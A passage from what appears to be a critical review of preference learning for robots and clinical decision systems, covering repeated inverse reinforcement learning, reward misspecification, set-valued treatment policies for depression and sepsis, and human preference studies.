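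Such habits also persist when options are not tied. In *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans*, Treviño, Medina-Coss y León and Haro (2020) found stable biases towards one side in both mice and humans, and note that such biases are very common even when they reduce reward. *Isomorphic decisional biases across perceptual tasks* describes biases of this kind as having "no apparent goal or function".

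Some regularities in behaviour come from beliefs rather than preferences. According to *Strategies for Selecting Routes through Real-World Environments*, people planning routes through Pittsburgh or Chicago tend to favour ones that go south, possibly because they associate north with uphill. If so, a robot that learned to send them south on flat ground would be acting on their mistaken belief that north is uphill.

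An observer cannot tell these cases apart by counting choices, however many trips they see. Raising the price of the favourite option helps more, as with the shopper's left-hand can.

### A personal reward added to the task

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a model in which every preference has such a price. A person brings the same personal reward $\theta$ to every task, and in a task with reward $R$ she maximises the sum

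$$Y = R + \theta.$$

The robot knows $R$ and has to work out $\theta$. In the parking example, $R$ rewards getting the car into the space, while $\theta$ includes the courtesy that stops a driver from boxing in her neighbours. Under strict tie-breaking, courtesy could only decide between ways to park that are equally good under $R$, whereas in the additive model it can make her accept one that is worse under $R$.

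The robot cannot identify $\theta$ from a single task. If shop A is 5 minutes away, shop B is 6 minutes away and the commuter goes to B, then quiet is worth at least one minute to her. It could be worth 1.5 minutes or 7, and watching her repeat the same trip would not narrow this down, so the robot has to see her in different tasks.

Observing a person in enough different tasks leaves little ambiguity about her personal reward. Amin and colleagues prove that two personal rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every task only if they differ by the same constant in every state. For two candidates $\theta$ and $\theta'$, their proof creates a tie by setting the task reward to $R = -\theta'$. A person whose personal reward is $\theta'$ then has a total reward of zero in every state, so all her options are tied. A person whose personal reward is $\theta$ has a total of $\theta - \theta'$.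 Unless this total is the same in every state, one can connect two states so that she strictly prefers to move from one to the other.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning cannot distinguish a reward function from the same function multiplied by two, but here the difference is detectable because $R$ has known units and provides a scale to measure against.

### Eight demonstrations

If the robot can also choose the tasks, it can find $\theta$ quickly. Amin and colleagues use one reference state with a reward of 0. In every other state $s$, the person can either stay forever or move permanently to the reference state. She stays if $\theta(s) + R(s)$ is positive and leaves if it is negative, so each demonstration shows whether $\theta(s)$ is above or below $-R(s)$. The robot then changes $R(s)$ to test the middle of the remaining range for $\theta(s)$. It can do this for all states at once,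 so the number of demonstrations does not grow with the number of states.

If $\theta(s)$ lies between −1 and 1, the range is $2/2^n$ wide after $n$ demonstrations. It is 0.0156 wide after seven demonstrations and 0.0078 after eight, so the robot needs eight to get the range below 0.01. The table shows the search when the person's $\theta(s)$ is 0.37.

| Demonstration | $R(s)$ | Her total for staying | Her choice | Remaining range for $\theta(s)$ |
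|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.370 | stays | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.130 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.120 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.005 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5 | −0.3125 | 0.058 | stays | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 6 | −0.3438 | 0.026 | stays | 0.3438 to 0.375 |
| 7 | −0.3594 | 0.011 | stays | 0.3594 to 0.375 |
| 8 | −0.3672 | 0.003 | stays | 0.3672 to 0.375 |

The search moves the task reward towards −0.37, where she would be indifferent between staying and leaving. The task reward at that point cancels her preference, so it measures how strong the preference is. The additive model therefore also measures preference at a tie, even though it allows preference to override the task.

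That tie is in her total, $Y$, but the strict definition is about ties in $R$. Only the first demonstration is a tie in $R$, and it shows only that she likes staying, not how much. In the other seven, leaving has the higher $R$, so under the strict definition she makes an error each of the five times she stays. Those errors show how much she likes staying.

Eight demonstrations are enough only if she never makes a mistake, which is hard when she is nearly indifferent between the options. If she chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards on this scale, she would give the right answer 59% of the time in the first demonstration and barely more than half the time in the last. One wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and it never returns to the correct half. With real people, the robot would have to repeat its questions, especially the later ones.

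### When nobody chooses the tasks

A household robot usually has to do tasks as they arise. Amin and colleagues have it propose a policy for each one. The person steps in only if the policy's discounted average reward per step is more than $\epsilon$ below that of her best policy. This counts as a mistake, and she then demonstrates what she wanted.

The robot keeps track of an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that contains every $\theta$ still in play, and acts as if the centre were correct. A demonstration after a mistake rules out everything on one side of the centre, and the robot draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the rest. If $\theta$ consists of $d$ unknown numbers, each mistake multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. The volume cannot shrink forever, because the robot never rules out values very close to the truth. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

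$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}.$$

The floor has nine states, one of which is the reference state, so $d = 8$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ the bound is about 1,000 mistakes, which is large for a floor of nine tiles. But it holds over any number of tasks, even if an opponent picks them. Amin and colleagues also show that an opponent can force any method to make mistakes in proportion to $d \log(1/\epsilon)$, so some dependence on $d$ is unavoidable.

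A robot can stop making mistakes without finding $\theta$. If the commuter faces the same two shops every morning, the robot can copy her choice after one demonstration and please her from then on, but it will still be unable to determine what to do when the quiet shop moves.

### What obedience shows

The two models differ most when a person does what $R$ prescribes. If a commuter goes to the nearer shop, we can infer nothing about her tastes under strict tie-breaking, but under the additive model we can infer that quiet is worth no more to her than the extra walking time. In the table, shop A is always 5 minutes away and $q$ is the value of quiet to her, in minutes.

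| Route past B | She goes to | Strict tie-breaking | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | B | she may prefer B | $q \ge 0$ |
| 6 minutes | A | nothing | $q \le 1$ |
| 12 minutes | A | nothing | $q \le 7$ |
| 6 minutes | B | an error or a perceived tie | $q \ge 1$ |

In general, when a person obeys the task, the gap in task reward is the upper limit on how strong their contrary preference could be. If the additive model is true, obeying is strong evidence of a weak preference when the gap is tiny, but almost uninformative when it is large. A nurse who never departs from protocol might have strong preferences that she keeps to herself at work, but an observer who used the additive model would conclude that she barely cares.

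Gradually raising the price of two liked options could show which model fits. A strict tie-breaker drops both as soon as the price rises at all. Someone who ignores differences below a tolerance drops both at the same price, even if she likes one far more than the other. Under the additive model, she drops the one she likes more at a higher price. Tripathi's commuter takes a longer route to the quiet shop, but her walks could distinguish a tolerance from a trade-off only if she had a second liking of a different strength.

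Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about obvious choices in a setting without routes. A doctor decides whether to treat a patient who has a heart attack with probability $q$. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of $c$, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of $1-c$. The expected loss is therefore $(1-q)c$ with treatment and $q(1-c)$ without it. These losses are equal at $q = c$, and the doctor treats whenever $q$ is higher.

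If every patient is certainly sick or certainly healthy, all doctors act alike and the treatment threshold $c$ could be anything between 0 and 1. If a doctor treats at a 25% probability of sickness but not at 15%, $c$ lies between those values. An observer who cannot choose the patients needs on the order of $1/(p_c\,\epsilon)$ decisions to find $c$ to within $\epsilon$, where $p_c$ is the density of patients near $c$. With patients spread evenly over all probabilities and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is roughly a hundred decisions. If no patients fall near the threshold, more data will not help.

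### Four explanations for one detour

All of this assumes that the person's choices reflect what she wants. Consider a driver who takes twenty minutes longer than the best route under $R$ would take. She may like the coast road, have missed a turn, or not know about the bypass. Or she may know that the bypass floods in winter, which the designer of $R$ forgot. A robot driving her tomorrow should take the coast road in the first case and the bypass in the next two. In the last case it should avoid the bypass, and someone should correct $R$ for all drivers.

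Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot decide between such explanations. They model a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply produce the observed behaviour.

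Applied to the driver, this allows some absurd pairs:

- She plans well and wants exactly what she did at each moment.
- She wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible.
- She wants nothing, and her planner happens to produce this route.

Simplicity gives little reason to reject these absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for any pair already contains the behaviour, since running the planner on the reward produces it. A few more instructions turn that behaviour into any of the absurd pairs, so they are all close to the shortest possible. For example, reversing both the reward and the planner of a sensible pair takes only two minus signs.

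They argue that the sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to describe when each human bias operates and how strongly. This last step is a conjecture, and the proofs assume a programming language in which the basic conversions are short. Even without the conjecture, we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

Choosing between explanations of the same behaviour requires an assumption about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann call this assumption normative because it cannot be learned from observing behaviour. People often make such assumptions about each other, and often agree. When a driver swears and makes a U-turn, for example, people assume she took a wrong turn, not that she was enjoying the view. The rule that Tripathi and colleagues use to build $R_H$, that preference must break ties, is also a normative assumption. So is the idea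 that people choose at random among equally good options, though the experiment with 32 participants suggests that this is often false.

Some wrong assumptions do more harm than others. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, report that methods that assume perfectly optimal behaviour are very sensitive to errors in that assumption. Methods that assume noisy choices, with better actions more likely, tolerate at least moderate errors. But none of the standard assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition rule.

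Whether someone appears to have a preference can depend on the discount factor the observer chooses. For example, someone takes a reward of 5 now over a reward of 10 in five steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later reward is worth 5.9, so she seems to have a preference for the first option worth at least 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the later reward is worth only 3.3, and she is just doing the task. The same problem arises with the transition rule when people think north is uphill, because they plan on a different map from the observer's.

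### When the written reward is wrong

The flooded bypass is a case where the person is right and $R$ is wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward a designer writes as evidence about what she wants, to be read in light of the situations she had in mind. Write $R^*$ for the reward she really wants. They assume that she writes $R$ with probability

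$$P(R \mid R^*) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[R^*(\zeta)]},$$

where $\zeta$ is the path of a robot that follows $R$ in the training environment, and $\beta$ is how good she is at writing rewards. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave under $R$ in training and then runs inverse reinforcement learning, as if she had demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times.

*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer tests it on maps with grass and dirt, and never thinks of lava. Any reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour on those maps, so all of them are equally consistent with the reward $R$ she wrote. A robot that takes $R$ literally may drive straight into lava, while one that samples many possible true rewards $R^*$ and plans for the worst case goes around it.

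In simulations, the robot that planned for the worst avoided lava much more reliably than the robot that took its reward literally, though both did worse when the designer's reward depended on a program that first had to classify the terrain. Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold. The designers were simulated, so the experiments do not test whether real designers make mistakes of this form.

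This matters for the tie-breaker definition because ties in $R$ give users their freedom to choose. If the designer considered two routes and $R$ ties them, she probably did not mind which one the robot took, since she could easily have written a reward that favoured one. But if $R$ ties dirt with lava because she never thought of lava, the tie is no evidence that she would accept either. A robot should be more cautious about letting a user's preference break the second kind of tie.

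It should also be slower to call a departure from $R$ a preference if the designer never tested the situation. Checking whether other drivers avoid the bypass would help. If they all do, a fault in $R$ is more likely than a shared preference for the coast, although people can also share a misconception.

### People who are still learning

Ignorance tends to be temporary. A commuter who has just moved to the area may go to the loud shop for a week before she discovers the quiet one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone like her, who chooses poorly at first and then improves.

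If we assume only that the learner's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, an observer can learn which action is best. Copying her last action in each state works almost as well as her own learning does. But in general he cannot learn how much better that action is than the others. The proof considers a learner who always takes the same action. She may value all actions equally, or value that one at 1 and the rest at 0, and the observer cannot tell the complete tie from the strict preference however long he watches.

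The observer can infer more if she chooses noisily, taking each action with a probability that rises exponentially with her current estimate of its value. Her mistakes are then informative, because she makes them more often when they lose her less value. If she goes to shop B on 73% of mornings and the noise parameter is 1, B is worth about 1 more to her than A. The observer can count how often she takes each action and convert the frequencies into differences in value. Her confused first week distorts the count less as the months go by. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks over time if her own estimates converge and no action becomes vanishingly rare.

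An observer can infer the preferences of an occasionally careless person more easily than those of a perfectly consistent one, but only if he knows how her carelessness works. Someone who goes to the left-hand target 71% of the time out of habit would still mislead him about her preference. The results are also mathematical and include no data from people, and a noisy chooser of this kind keeps making mistakes however well she knows the shops.

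### What complete knowledge costs

Tripathi avoids the problem by assuming that the person knows the environment completely. This assumption fits a commuter who has visited both shops for years much better than it fits a new user of an unfamiliar robot.

Tripathi's limit on lost reward measures the size of a loss, which is a poor guide to its cause. A small mistake stays within the limit, so the robot learns it as a preference and repeats it indefinitely. The driver who avoids the flooded bypass loses twenty minutes according to $R$, so the robot rejects her route as incompatible with the task, although she is right to avoid the flood and the robot is about to drive into it. Since every gap counts as preference, her behaviour can never count as evidence against $R$.

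Defining preference as a choice among tied options is also in some tension with the method Tripathi uses to learn $R_H$, a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In that model, people sometimes take worse paths by chance. A single wrong turn can therefore count as noise, but a mistake that a person makes every day becomes part of the reward learned for her.

Tripathi mentions earlier work that assumes the opposite, that the person and the robot understand the task differently, and has the robot coach the person. A robot could borrow a little of this before it decides what a detour means, by telling the driver that the bypass is twenty minutes faster and watching what she does the next day. If she switches, she probably hadn't known. If she keeps to the coast road, the robot can ask her why, and she may mention the flooding.

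## Computational experiments: a grid, a highway and patient records

Tripathi's thesis contains the only direct test of the tie-breaker definition. In two simulated tasks, she decides which users' preferences a robot should accept. She first trains an agent on the task reward, $R$, to get an optimal policy. She then estimates $R_H$ from a user's demonstrations, adjusting the estimate until a policy trained on it visits each state about as often as the user did. This second policy stands in for the user. She runs both policies many times in a simulator where outcomes are partly random.

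Tripathi accepts the user's policy when its returns fall within her 95% range. This range runs from the optimal policy's highest return down to the value that 95% of the optimal policy's returns exceed.

### Three users on a grid

The first task is a game in which a robot moves around a five-by-five grid. Reaching the goal gives +20 and hitting a bomb gives −3, and either one ends the game. A cell in a gap between walls gives +1 without ending the game. Each cell in the top row is lava and gives −1, and every move has a small penalty. An optimal robot collects the +1 on its way to the goal.

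Tripathi tested three users:

- The first reaches the goal but misses the +1. All of her returns fall inside the range, so her policy is acceptable.
- The second runs into the bomb, and her policy is unacceptable.
- The third takes a longer route that collects the +1 and sometimes reaches the goal. Her returns fall partly inside the range. Tripathi keeps the runs that do and learns a new policy from them, and a heat map shows that the new policy no longer circles the bomb.

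None of these users chooses between tied options. The first gives up a reward of 1, so under the strict definition she has made an error or sees a tie where $R$ has none. Her policy passes only because the threshold allows some loss. The grid therefore tests the threshold and provides little evidence about whether preferences break ties.

The threshold can reject a user whose expected return exactly equals the agent's. For example, a certain return of 2 has the same expected return as a gamble that returns 4 or 0 with equal probability. If the trained agent happens to take the certain 2, the range contains only that value, and every run of a user who prefers the gamble falls outside it. If the agent happens to take the gamble, the range is 0 to 4, and a user who prefers the certain 2 passes.

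### Two drivers on a highway

The second task is a driving simulation with three lanes. At each step the driver can speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing. The reward is higher for a suitable speed, a safe distance and few lane changes, with 10 added for lasting 30 time steps without a collision. Tripathi recorded demonstrations by driving the car with a keyboard. The estimate of $R_H$ is a weighted sum of nine features: six distances to nearby vehicles, the car's speed, its heading and whether it has crashed.

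One driver speeds, follows too closely, overtakes constantly and eventually crashes, and her returns lie outside the range. Another sometimes speeds or gets too close but never crashes, and some of her returns lie inside the range. Tripathi reports that a policy learned from the acceptable runs does not drive dangerously.

This may not hold in general, because sorting runs by their returns can hide a risk. Suppose speeding leads to a crash in one run out of ten and otherwise lowers the return only slightly. The filter removes the run with the crash and keeps the other nine, all of which include speeding. A policy learned from those nine runs will also speed, and so will crash in one run out of ten. Tripathi gives no crash rate for her filtered policy, so we can't tell whether this happened.

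### The noise sets the tolerance

The driving simulator normally moves vehicles without randomness, so Tripathi added random noise to their speed and steering. Choosing the noise also set how much reward a user may give up, because that amount depends on how widely the optimal policy's returns vary. If the returns follow a bell curve, the lower limit is about 1.6 standard deviations below the average, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the permitted loss.

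On the grid, a little more noise could change the limit abruptly. If we ignore discounting and the penalty for moves, a successful optimal run returns 21. When slips carry the optimal robot into the bomb in 4% of its runs, more than 95% of runs succeed, so the lower limit is 21 and a user who heads for the bomb fails the test. At 6%, the limit falls to about −3, the return of a failed run, and the same user can pass even though she gives up more than 20 points of reward every time. With no slips, the test allows only exact ties, as on the nine tiles.

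The experiments are weak evidence for the definition. They use five user policies, apparently made to produce a clear pass, clear failures and cases in between. The results are mostly plots, and the text doesn't give the robot's chance of slipping or the value of the threshold in either task. Tripathi doesn't compare her method with any other. She cites earlier work that discards demonstrations whose returns fall below a threshold, and her method differs from it mainly in where the threshold comes from. No step of the procedure refers to ties, so it would accept and reject the same users if their preferences were a second reward added to the task, as in the model of Amin and colleagues.

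### Treatments for depression

A more useful question may be how much choice ties and near ties leave in problems that weren't designed to have them. Two of the papers on set-valued policies, which offer several acceptable actions instead of one, applied their methods to patient records.

Milani Fard and Pineau used data from a trial with more than 4,000 patients with depression. The trial included 19 treatments, and each patient could go through up to four steps of treatment. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers at any step and 0 otherwise. The model represents a patient only by the current step and by which of four ranges her symptom score falls in. The table shows how many treatments the policy offers at the second step for each margin.

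| Symptom score | 0% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 to below 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 to below 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 to 27 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

Under the strict definition, with no margin, each group has a single best treatment, as expected when values are estimated from data, so a patient's preferences would never matter at this step. With a margin of 2%, every group has at least two options. Patients with the mildest symptoms can choose cognitive therapy, either of two antidepressants, or a combination of two drugs, and many people would care a great deal whether they talk to a therapist or take a pill.

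The loss from allowing this choice is small. If the best plan gives a patient a 50% chance of recovery, a 2% margin keeps the chance at 49% or higher. But there may be too little data to support such fine distinctions. If two groups of 100 patients each received a different treatment and about half of each group recovered, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the recovery rates by about 7 percentage points. A treatment just outside the 2% margin could easily be the best one. Milani Fard and Pineau leave this uncertainty to future work.

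They also suggest showing doctors the whole table. A doctor could use a small margin when she wants to rely on the system and a larger one when she trusts her own assessment more, so the margin would reflect her confidence rather than the patient's wishes.

### Half the states in a sepsis model

Tang and colleagues studied sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs, in the records of 20,940 intensive care patients, of whom 14% died in hospital. Every four hours, a doctor chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. This makes 25 possible actions. The researchers used 48 measurements to group patients into 750 states, and gave a reward of +100 for survival, −100 for death and 0 at every step before the outcome.

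With a margin of 5%, half of the states had more than one acceptable action. Tang and colleagues then estimated how patients would do under the optimal policy and under the set-valued one. Nobody had treated patients according to either policy, so the researchers used two statistical methods that combine a model of outcomes with the records of patients whose treatment matched the policy.

| | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted doubly robust estimate |
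|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Set-valued policy, 5% margin | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| Loss | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Tang and colleagues estimate the loss at roughly 5 to 8%, though the second method gives less than 3%. The first estimate exceeds the 5% margin, which is supposed to cover even the worst choices from the set. The two methods also differ by more than 5 points on the same set-valued policy. Their standard errors are only 0.6 and 0.3, so the choice of method affects the estimates more than sampling error does.

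The losses look larger when expressed as deaths. Without discounting, a return of 91.6 means that 4.2% of patients die, and a return of 84.3 means that 7.9% die. By the second method, deaths rise from 3.9% to 5.2%. The doctors' actual treatment had a return of 73.1, or about 13% deaths, so the optimal policy would have prevented more than two thirds of those deaths. An improvement that large, estimated from records alone, is a reason to distrust the estimates. Tang and colleagues warn that such evaluations have serious limits, and say they mainly wanted to see whether the near-equal actions were reasonable.

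They also found that patients in healthier states had more options on average. They attribute this to the choice of treatment affecting the outcome less when a patient is stable. This is plausible, but the margin would produce some of the pattern anyway, because it is relative and so allows a larger absolute loss in value for healthier patients.

Scoring death as −100 makes the margin especially tight for sicker patients. A patient with a 95% chance of survival has an expected return of 90, so a 5% margin allows a drop of up to 2.25 percentage points in her chance of survival. A patient with a 55% chance has an expected return of only 10, so the same margin allows a drop of up to 0.25 points. If death scored 0, it would allow up to 2.75. Below a 50% chance, the expected return is negative, so a percentage of it no longer works as a margin and the algorithm uses the ordinary Q-learning update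 instead.

### Doing everything and doing nothing

The algorithm rated very high doses of both fluids and vasopressors as nearly equal to giving neither, which looks odd. Tang and colleagues, one of whom is a critical care physician, suggest that only the sickest patients get the highest doses, and that these patients may be so ill that their outcome is the same with or without these treatments.

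Two treatments may also look tied because the records omit something doctors can see. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the records only partly capture. Suppose one of the 750 states contains two kinds of patients whom a doctor can tell apart at the bedside but not from the 48 measurements. The severely ill have an 80% chance of survival with high doses and 60% without. The others have an 80% chance without any treatment. If doctors give high doses to the first group and nothing to the second, 80% of each group survives, and the two actions look tied. If a doctor then broke the tie by preference and chose no treatment, a severely ill patient's chance of survival would fall from 80% to 60%.

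Sparse data could have a similar effect. Tang and colleagues allowed an action in a state if it occurred there at least five times in the training data. With five patients, one more death changes the survival rate by 20 percentage points. The estimates also draw on what happens in later states, which brings in data from more patients, but the estimate for a rare action in a rare state still depends on very little data.

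Even if the two actions really are tied on survival, they are not equally good treatment. Tang and colleagues expected that using survival as the reward would make many actions look nearly equal. In their example, different drug doses keep patients alive equally well, but the larger ones cause severe side effects. A crude reward leaves more room for the user's preferences, but it can also leave out part of the task. Avoiding organ damage is part of treating a patient. If $R$ omits it, the tie-breaker definition counts a doctor's concern about it as her preference, and counts another doctor who ignores it as doing the task just as well.

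*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) describes one policy trained only to reduce pain and another trained to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Under the first reward, two doses that relieve pain equally well are tied even if one kills more patients. The second reward gives death ten times the weight of pain, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, so a certain death outweighs any relief of pain. But reducing average pain by a tenth of the scale offsets a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of death, which a lexicographic order that put survival first would not allow.

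Several researchers want better rewards for this reason. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer*, call reward design the bottleneck for using reinforcement learning in clinical decisions, and want researchers to benchmark it and publish it as a contribution in itself. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, use written clinical notes because the outcomes that matter are sparse, delayed and hard to specify. A richer reward will break many of the ties that survival alone leaves, but the resulting rankings may be fragile. *medR* (2026) cites evidence that small changes in a reward's weights can change a policy profoundly, and the ranking of nearly tied options is the easiest to reverse.

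### Ties that more data would break

Some recent methods treat options as tied when the data cannot distinguish them, rather than when their values fall within a set margin. Marrero uses statistical significance to do this. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple version for a single decision. For each treatment, the method computes a lower and an upper confidence bound on the expected outcome. It then offers every treatment whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound.

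For example, suppose treatments A, B and C have estimated success rates of 70%, 64% and 55%, each give or take 5 points. A has the highest lower bound, 65%. B could be as high as 69%, so it stays in the set, while C could be at most 60% and drops out. With four times as many patients, the uncertainty shrinks to about 2.5 points. A's lower bound becomes 67.5% and B's upper bound 66.5%, so only A remains.

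A patient who prefers B could have it after the small study but not after the large one, even though the treatments and her wishes haven't changed. This is reasonable if a tie means that nobody knows which treatment is better, but odd if it means that the difference is too small to matter, since a large enough study can detect a difference of any size.

In simulated data, we can compare the sets of recommended treatments with the truth. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues simulated patients with four possible treatments. For about two thirds of the patients, two treatments are exactly tied for best, and for the rest a third treatment is best. A policy that recommends only one treatment cannot express the tie. Among patients with a tie, their method found exactly the two tied treatments for 81% when it used a suitable linear model, and for 31% when it used a random forest, a more flexible model.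 The linear version recommended 1.6 treatments per patient on average, close to the true figure, while the random forest version recommended 2.6. Their second method, built on a poor initial policy, recommended 3.5 of the four. Much of the choice a patient appears to have can therefore be the result of a weak model.

*Near-Equivalent Q-Learning Policies for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Yazzourh and Moodie, 2026) again uses a margin in value and also begins with simulated patients. Each patient has ten characteristics, and the sum of two of them determines which of two treatments is better. The treatments tie exactly only if that sum is 0, which has probability zero. With a margin of half a unit of outcome, the treatments count as near-equivalent for about 23% of patients. The model's wrong recommendations were mostly for patients whose sum was close to 0, for whom the wrong treatment is only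 slightly worse.

Their second simulation covers six months of chemotherapy, with eleven possible doses each month. Even with a margin of 90%, the near-equivalent policies had almost the same combined tumour size and toxicity as the optimal one, and Yazzourh and Moodie conclude that there is a broad plateau of nearly optimal treatment. This evidence is limited because their method applies the margin at only one stage, to keep the number of treatment sequences manageable, and optimises the others as usual. The resulting policies therefore have little opportunity to differ.

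Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also applied their methods to real records. In 18,538 cycles of fertility treatment, several of the six possible doses were acceptable for most patients. The outcome was the number of follicles, so a doctor could choose the lowest acceptable dose to reduce the risk of a dangerous overreaction of the ovaries. When the researchers adjusted a setting to shrink the sets of acceptable doses, the high doses dropped out first and the middle ones stayed. In a second dataset, of 32,480 accident victims, the decision was whether to give a massive blood transfusion. The method the researchers selected left both options open for 15% of the test patients.

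The value of such a set depends on what doctors pick from it, and the records can't show this because the doctors in them never saw the sets. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues therefore calculate the value under different assumptions about the choice, such as that doctors pick at random or that they favour the treatments doctors favoured in the past. A set with one excellent treatment and one poor one has a low value if doctors pick at random, but can have a high value if they follow past practice and doctors have usually avoided the poor treatment.

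## Studies of people choosing, comparing and demonstrating

Milani Fard and Pineau built a web game to study how people use a set of acceptable options, because experiments with doctors are costly and hard to arrange.

### A word game with hints

A player gets a target word, such as "marriage", and has ten clicks to reach as many Wikipedia pages containing it as she can. She may click any word on the current page. The game then searches Wikipedia for the clicked word together with a keyword from the page, and opens one of the top eight results at random.

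The hints came from a simple model of the game. The researchers sorted the pages into 20 topics, which became the states, and turned each topic's 20 typical keywords into a single action. A program made 200,000 random moves to estimate where each action led and how often it hit the target. The researchers used these estimates to compute a set-valued policy with a margin of 10%, and the game highlighted the words this policy allowed.

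The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some saw the highlighting and some did not. A program that followed the model's optimal policy also played. The table gives the average number of hits. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large between the two groups of players if the highlighting had no effect.

| Target word | Program | Players without hints | Players with hints | p-value |
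|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

Each group had between 67 and 123 players. The hints helped for three of the four words, though the evidence is only moderate. A standard correction for running four tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125, and only the result for "marriage" meets it. The researchers also tried three other words but could not collect enough data for them.

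Hits are the task reward, so these gains are not evidence of preference. Breaking an exact tie by taste leaves a player's average score unchanged, and breaking a near tie by taste lowers it slightly, but here the scores went up. For "marriage", players with hints scored 40% more than the program, which would be impossible if the model's optimal policy were also optimal in the game.

The likely explanation is that the players had information the model lacked, and Milani Fard and Pineau also credit the players' knowledge for the result. The model represents a page only by its topic and treats 20 keywords as one action, while a player can read the page and guess that "wedding" is a better choice than "church". Options that tied in the model were therefore not tied in the game. These false ties were useful because players could break them with what they knew, whereas a false tie in the sepsis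 records was dangerous because a doctor might break it by personal taste.

No group saw hints for only the single best action, so some of the gain may come from the highlighting rather than from having a choice. To detect a player's taste, researchers would need a game with words that lead to the target equally often, and a record of which of those words each player keeps clicking.

### Two ways to score a clip

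Identifying tied options requires knowing the reward, so in the main experiment in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, the researchers chose a reward and taught it to the participants. In the task, a delivery van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns \$50, hitting a sheep costs \$50, and either one ends the trip. Each move costs \$1, or \$2 on brick, while a coin adds \$1 and a roadblock subtracts \$1.

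Participants learned these amounts by driving the van on practice maps. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, usually three moves long, and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

The researchers tested 143 people and kept the answers of 50. They dropped 58 for low scores on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. The second exclusion is much like the tie-breaker definition, because it treats a choice that is clearly worse under the reward as a mistake rather than a preference. This is reasonable when the instructions tell people to make as much money as possible, but it makes the remaining 1,812 answers evidence of how people judge a task they have accepted, with little evidence of what they like beyond it.

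The researchers compared two explanations of the answers. One is the model that Christiano and colleagues used, in which people compare the reward collected during each clip. The other says that people compare regret, which is how far the actions in the clip reduce the best return still available. When outcomes are certain, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big],$$

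where $R(\sigma)$ is the reward collected in the clip and $V^*(s)$ is the highest $Q^*$ in state $s$. A clip made up of optimal actions has a regret of 0. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns differences in regret into choices, with the lower regret more likely to win.

Three two-move clips on the nine-tile floor, without discounting, show how the explanations differ. In "Approach", the robot goes from the bottom left corner to the centre. In "Retreat", it goes from the centre to the bottom left corner. In "Arrival", it goes from the top left corner to the goal.

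| Clip | Value at start | Reward collected | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 7 | −2 | 9 | 0 |
| Retreat | 9 | −2 | 7 | 4 |
| Arrival | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Approach and Retreat tie on collected reward, so the collected-reward model predicts an even split between them, although the robot in Approach is heading for the goal and the one in Retreat is walking away from it. The regret model predicts that people pick Approach 98% of the time. Approach and Arrival tie on regret, so the regret model predicts an even split, while the collected-reward model predicts that people almost always pick Arrival.

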